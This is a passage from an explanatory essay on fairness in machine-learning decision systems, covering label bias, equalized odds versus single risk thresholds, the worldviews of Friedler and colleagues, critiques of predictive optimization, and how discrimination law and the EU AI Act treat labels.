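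A developer can calculate V from the records, but C depends on the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted new arrests from age and past arrests, and another also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows who really reoffended, so the researchers simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. The model without the district ranked people better if those arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, while the model with it was better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

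In healthcare, an independent measure of need allows a firmer test. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict medical spending, using the synthetic patient data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model used 150 features. The other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending and demographic details. The researchers counted patients as high-need if they had at least three chronic conditions the following year. Whatever the program's size, the smaller model enrolled more high-need patients and more Black patients. This improvement did not require changing the label, but the hospital would still have needed the illness data to learn that dropping those features helped.

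Leaving out a feature is a crude correction. In the simplified model of policing and arrests, Mikhaeil and colleagues found that a measurement model that included the neighbourhood as a feature predicted offending better than either ordinary model, and its errors were unrelated to policing. This measurement model was given nearly correct values of β and γ. Without the neighbourhood, even the measurement model made errors that varied with the level of policing.

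## Whether the criteria are worth using without a trusted outcome

Every correction needs information from outside the record, such as blood tests for a random sample of patients. An auditor who cannot get any has to decide whether equalized odds is worth computing at all. The argument against it runs as follows:

1. Equalized odds is fair because people with the same true outcome have an equal claim to the same decision.
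2. Auditors rely on the recorded label to identify these people.
3. Errors in the label differ between groups.
4. Equal error rates on the record therefore do not guarantee equal treatment for people with equal claims.

Some critics reject the first premise and would abandon equalized odds even if every label were correct.

### Do people with the same outcome have the same claim?

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that because a bank has only evidence about whether an applicant will repay, it should usually treat applicants alike if the best estimate of their risk is the same, whatever their group. Equalized odds can require something very different, as the first lending example shows. The bank held both groups to one standard, yet their true positive rates were far apart. To equalize the odds, it had to refuse some applicants from group a with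 an 80% chance of repaying and approve some from group b with a 30% chance.

The single standard follows from weighing benefits against harms. If preventing a violent crime has benefit b and detaining a defendant does harm c, detaining someone with risk r has an average net benefit of rb − c, which is positive only if r is above c/b. A society willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime should set the threshold at 25% for everyone. Error rates depend on how risk is spread above and below the threshold, so they usually differ between groups even when the threshold is the same. Economists call this infra-marginality.

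In Broward County, 21% of Black and 12% of White defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated each defendant's risk and calculated that the best way to equalize false positive rates would be to detain White defendants whose risk exceeded 17% and Black defendants whose risk exceeded 31%. (The paper prints these figures in reverse, which contradicts its explanation that White defendants would face too strict a threshold.) The court would then detain some White defendants who pose less risk than Black defendants it releases. If most violence happens within communities, Black residents would bear most of the risk from the lenient threshold.

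Corbett-Davies and Goel also dispute the claim that comparing error rates encourages better data. Their model ranked risk slightly more accurately among Black defendants than among White defendants (0.76 against 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing), although its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They then deliberately worsened the scores for Black defendants by replacing the scores of low-risk and high-risk people with their average. The false positive rate for Black defendants fell, and it matched the White rate when their ranking accuracy was 0.57, barely better than guessing. This is a good objection to comparing false positive rates alone. It is weaker against equalized odds, which also compares true positive rates, because such poor scores would identify far fewer of the Black defendants who do offend and would almost certainly fail that comparison.

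Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) broaden the critique in a journal version with the same title. They prove that when a college wants both academically prepared students and a diverse student body, common fairness criteria almost always lead it to a policy that is worse on both counts than another it could have chosen. They recommend judging policies by their consequences.

A single threshold still requires a trusted outcome, because it is fair only if the risk estimates are right. At the clinic, a single threshold on scores trained on diagnoses set a much stricter bar for women than for men. Corbett-Davies and Goel call label bias "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning" and see no perfect solution. They suggest predicting outcomes that seem less prone to it, such as arrests for violent crime, but they cite evidence in a footnote that police arrest White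 offenders somewhat more often than Black offenders for robbery and assault. They also say that in lending, failure to pay "corresponds exactly to the event of interest", but that depends on how the data define default. In the credit data that Hardt and colleagues used, a late payment on any account counted as a default. Someone who rejects the first premise and uses a different criterion therefore still has the same problem with labels.

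### How far the record fails

The second premise describes auditors' habits, which they can change. Obermeyer and colleagues had illness counts as well as spending data, and the bias appeared when they switched to the illness counts. The premise is also harmless where the recorded outcome is reliable, as when a bank checks whether borrowers repaid the loan it is studying.

The evidence for the third premise is strong for drug arrests and medical spending but conflicting for supervisors' ratings. The argument does not fully depend on this premise, because when base rates differ, label errors that are equally common in both groups can still create a false gap.

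The conclusion holds for equalized odds but not for every comparison of error rates. A test of equal opportunity remains valid if the only label errors are positives recorded as negatives, and those errors are unrelated to the features. An audit against a doubtful label therefore cannot certify a model until someone specifies what kinds of error the label contains. This does not imply that auditors should stop.

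### Suspending the prediction

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan accept in *Classification* that satisfying separation does no good if the target variable is inadequate. But they reply that this concern applies equally to all supervised learning, and that people who cannot agree on an adequate target should perhaps suspend the use of supervised learning. If the hospital had only stopped computing fairness criteria, its spending model would still have underestimated Black patients' needs.

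Another chapter of the same textbook, *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, puts the question of whether to use a system at all before questions about its fairness between groups. It warns that many firms can equalize decisions between groups relatively easily without answering the more basic objection to using the system. Its account of the hospital's algorithm is also less charitable than the usual one. The health system may really have wanted to cut costs, regardless of whose health would benefit. If so, spending was an accurate label for a bad goal, and a better measure of illness would not have served that goal.

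When an institution stops using a model, someone still has to make the decision. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that an imperfect algorithm may be better than equally imperfect people with biases of their own. When St George's gave up its program, applicants again depended on the judgement of staff, from which the program had learned its prejudice. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* answers that a lone biased official is the wrong comparison, because models mostly replace bureaucracies, which have fixed rules and let people challenge a decision. Appeals help someone whose credit file contains a mistake, but they help less against prejudice if the people who hear them share it.

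Bad labels also may not damage prediction and auditing equally. The clinic's model that did not distinguish men from women failed its audit, but it ranked patients correctly, so with a fixed number of scans it would have selected the right patients. If the clinic had suspended the model, some patients would have missed a scan, though the clinic could not have learned this from the diagnoses alone.

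### Publishing the audit with its likely error

A flawed audit can still be evidence if the auditor reports how wrong the labels would have to be to overturn its result. At the clinic, the women's false positive rate falls to the men's only if 200 of the undiagnosed women are sick. Assuming the men's diagnoses are complete, the auditor can report that the tool sends healthy women for needless scans at a higher rate than healthy men unless doctors miss at least half of all sick women. A specialist can judge whether doctors plausibly miss that many, but an audit that reports only "fail" gives the specialist no such figure to assess.

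Reporting of this kind also shows which findings are robust to errors in the recorded outcomes. In the sensitivity analysis of COMPAS, the gap in false positive rates would remain even if 296 people who reoffended had been recorded as not reoffending, but 20 such errors would be enough to overturn the result of one calibration test.

A weakness of the method is that the record fits many limits on the error, so someone has to choose one. The clinic's tool would look fair if its maker could persuade people that doctors miss half of all sick women, and biased if a critic could persuade them that doctors miss few. With no limit, the audit would not show which sex fares worse. The method is therefore most useful where someone has independent evidence about the labels, even if it is rough.

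### Two worldviews

An auditor who believes that the groups are equal in truth has another option, which is to ignore the outcomes and test for demographic parity. Within a group, the selection rate is

selection rate = pT + (1 − p)F

where p is the true base rate and T and F are the true positive and false positive rates. If p is the same in both groups, a model with truly equal odds must also have equal selection rates. A gap in selection rates then proves that the model violates equalized odds, however bad the labels are. Equal selection rates prove much less. With p = 0.4, a tool with T = 80% and F = 20% selects 44% of a group, and so does a tool that picks 44% of it at random.

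*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) examines whether to presume equality and distinguishes three "spaces". For a college, the construct space contains what it wants to judge, such as an applicant's potential. The observed space contains what it can measure, such as test scores, and the decision space contains its decisions. In each space, the distance between two people measures how much they differ for the purpose at hand.

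Friedler and colleagues then describe two assumptions, or worldviews, about the part that nobody can see:

- "What you see is what you get" assumes that the distance between any two people in the observed space is within a small margin of their distance in the construct space. Test scores then compare applicants correctly.
- "We're all equal" assumes that the groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space. The formal measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance one would have to move the members of one group to make their distribution match the other's. Gaps in test scores then come from the tests.

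Friedler and colleagues prove that each worldview supports a different kind of rule. Under the first, a college that treats applicants with similar records similarly also treats applicants with similar potential similarly, because small errors in measurement and decision add up to a small error overall. This holds only for graded decisions, since a yes-or-no rule must accept some applicants and reject others who are nearly identical. Under the second worldview, giving each group nearly the same distribution of decisions ensures that the process does not increase the difference between the groups.

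*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that the worldview behind a criterion matters more than whether it compares individuals or groups. Someone who trusts the record can adopt calibration, a group criterion, because it permits different outcomes where the recorded base rates differ.

*Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) notes that the two worldviews contradict each other when recorded outcomes differ between groups. One treats the gap as real and the other treats all of it as error. The data are consistent with either view, or with any view in between. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of rearrest. Usually nobody can measure whether two groups reoffend equally often, so anyone who reasons about discrimination has to make an assumption about whether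 they do.

An auditor can compare the harm each mistake would do. Suppose the clinic can afford 600 scans, and a tool ranks every sick patient above every healthy one of the same sex but does not show how many are sick. The diagnoses suggest that 400 men and 200 women are sick.

| | If women are sick half as often as men | If women are sick as often as men |
|---|---|---|
| Scan 400 men and 200 women | Finds everyone who is sick | Misses 200 sick women |
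| Scan 300 men and 300 women | Misses 100 sick men and scans 100 healthy women | Misses 100 sick men and 100 sick women |

Scanning equal shares of men and women never finds more sick patients in this example. If the groups are equally sick, it spreads the missed cases evenly between them. If not, sick men go without scans that healthy women receive. Friedler and colleagues make the same point about their own result, that equalizing decisions when the groups really differ discriminates against the group that does better at the task.

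Their second reading of "we're all equal" avoids this factual dispute. On this reading, the groups may differ, but the college should act as if they did not, because the differences come from circumstances outside the applicants' control, such as the quality of their schools. Better records could not refute this view, because it concerns what people deserve. It could also support demographic parity for a bank whose records correctly show the effects of past injustice. It is harder to apply to the clinic, where a patient's need for a scan does not depend on who is to blame for the illness.

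Demographic parity can also damage later records. *Classification* describes a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The second group then performs worse on average and acquires a bad track record. A later auditor would see correct performance data and a real gap between the two groups of employees, but the company's own hiring caused that gap.

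### Outcomes that should not decide individual cases

Some researchers would go further than suspending models with bad labels. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, examine systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 such systems and studied eight in detail. In several, the outcome that the developers meant and the one they predicted were visibly different:

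| System | Outcome meant | Outcome predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster placement or several referrals within two years |
| Navigate, for universities | Dropping out | Varies, such as graduating within four years |
| Upstart, for lenders | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | Risk of suicide | Whether someone had assessed the person as at high risk |

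This mismatch is only one of seven flaws that Wang and colleagues identify, so correct labels alone would not satisfy them. A model may face a different population from the one it learned from. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score, drew on 1.5 million American cases. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, and courts there detain too many people. Some outcomes are also hard to predict. Epic, a health software company, claimed that its sepsis model scored 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, but a 2021 study measured 0.63. People may also have no effective way to contest a decision. A Dutch algorithm for detecting welfare fraud led to false accusations against 30,000 parents, many based on incorrect data.

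Wang and colleagues conclude that any such system is illegitimate by default, and that its developer must show how it avoids the seven flaws. In their 2022 draft they called the whole category "presumptively illegitimate", but in the version published in 2024 they argue instead that it fails on its own terms, since developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. For some flaws in some systems, their evidence is only partial or circumstantial.

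Wang and colleagues also think the flaws are hard to fix technically. But Impact Pro, one of the eight systems they examine, is a partial counterexample, because changing its label removed most of the measured racial gap in illness without requiring new inputs.

People who make decisions without a model also have targets, though they often don't write them down. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* cites a study by Johnson and Zhang of American housing authorities, which gave veterans priority over households with especially heavy rents, although helping those households seemed closer to the purpose of the aid. The reasons for this choice were hard to recover afterwards. A model would have forced the authorities to name a target, and critics can test a named target, as they did with medical spending. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) agrees that legitimacy comes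 before fairness, but argues that critics of automated decisions often have underdeveloped notions of legitimacy and so cannot say what would make a system legitimate. Even if developers have to prove that their system is legitimate, someone still has to decide what counts as proof.

### What the law requires of labels

American discrimination law has long dealt with a version of this question. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss, the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion, because the requirement excluded many Black employees and had little to do with job performance. If the diploma had been necessary for the job, the requirement would have been lawful. An employer who defends a hiring model on that ground needs evidence that it predicts good work, and biased performance reviews are poor evidence of that.

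Checks on selection rates don't use the label, but they show little about whether a practice is fair. The four-fifths rule, a common check, flags a practice if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. According to *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and it both flags practices that need no scrutiny and misses some that do. A 2019 Idaho bill, which never passed, would instead have required pretrial risk scores to have equal error rates. Courts would have had to check compliance against arrest records unless they found some other measure of offending.

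Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act covers how developers of high-risk systems label their data. It requires them to state what they assume the data measure and to examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. A hospital's supplier would have to state its assumption that spending stands for need, which is the assumption that went wrong. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

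Ceccon and colleagues criticize the Act for not specifying how a developer should show that it has looked hard enough for bias. A developer could compare error rates on the recorded labels, find them equal and report that it had checked. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) propose questions for teams to answer in writing about whether the prediction task is legitimate.

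Ceccon and colleagues instead propose a numerical Data Bias Profile, which reports their warning sign for label bias, the difference between the groups' shares of the data, and how well the other features reveal a person's group. They present it as a proof of concept, but it shows why a developer should not stop at checking the representation of groups, which laws and standards emphasize. The two groups' shares differ by 78 percentage points in the employment data and by 36 in the Adult income data, split by sex. Flipped labels did far more damage in the income data, where the features reveal a person's group more reliably, but a check of representation alone would flag the employment data.
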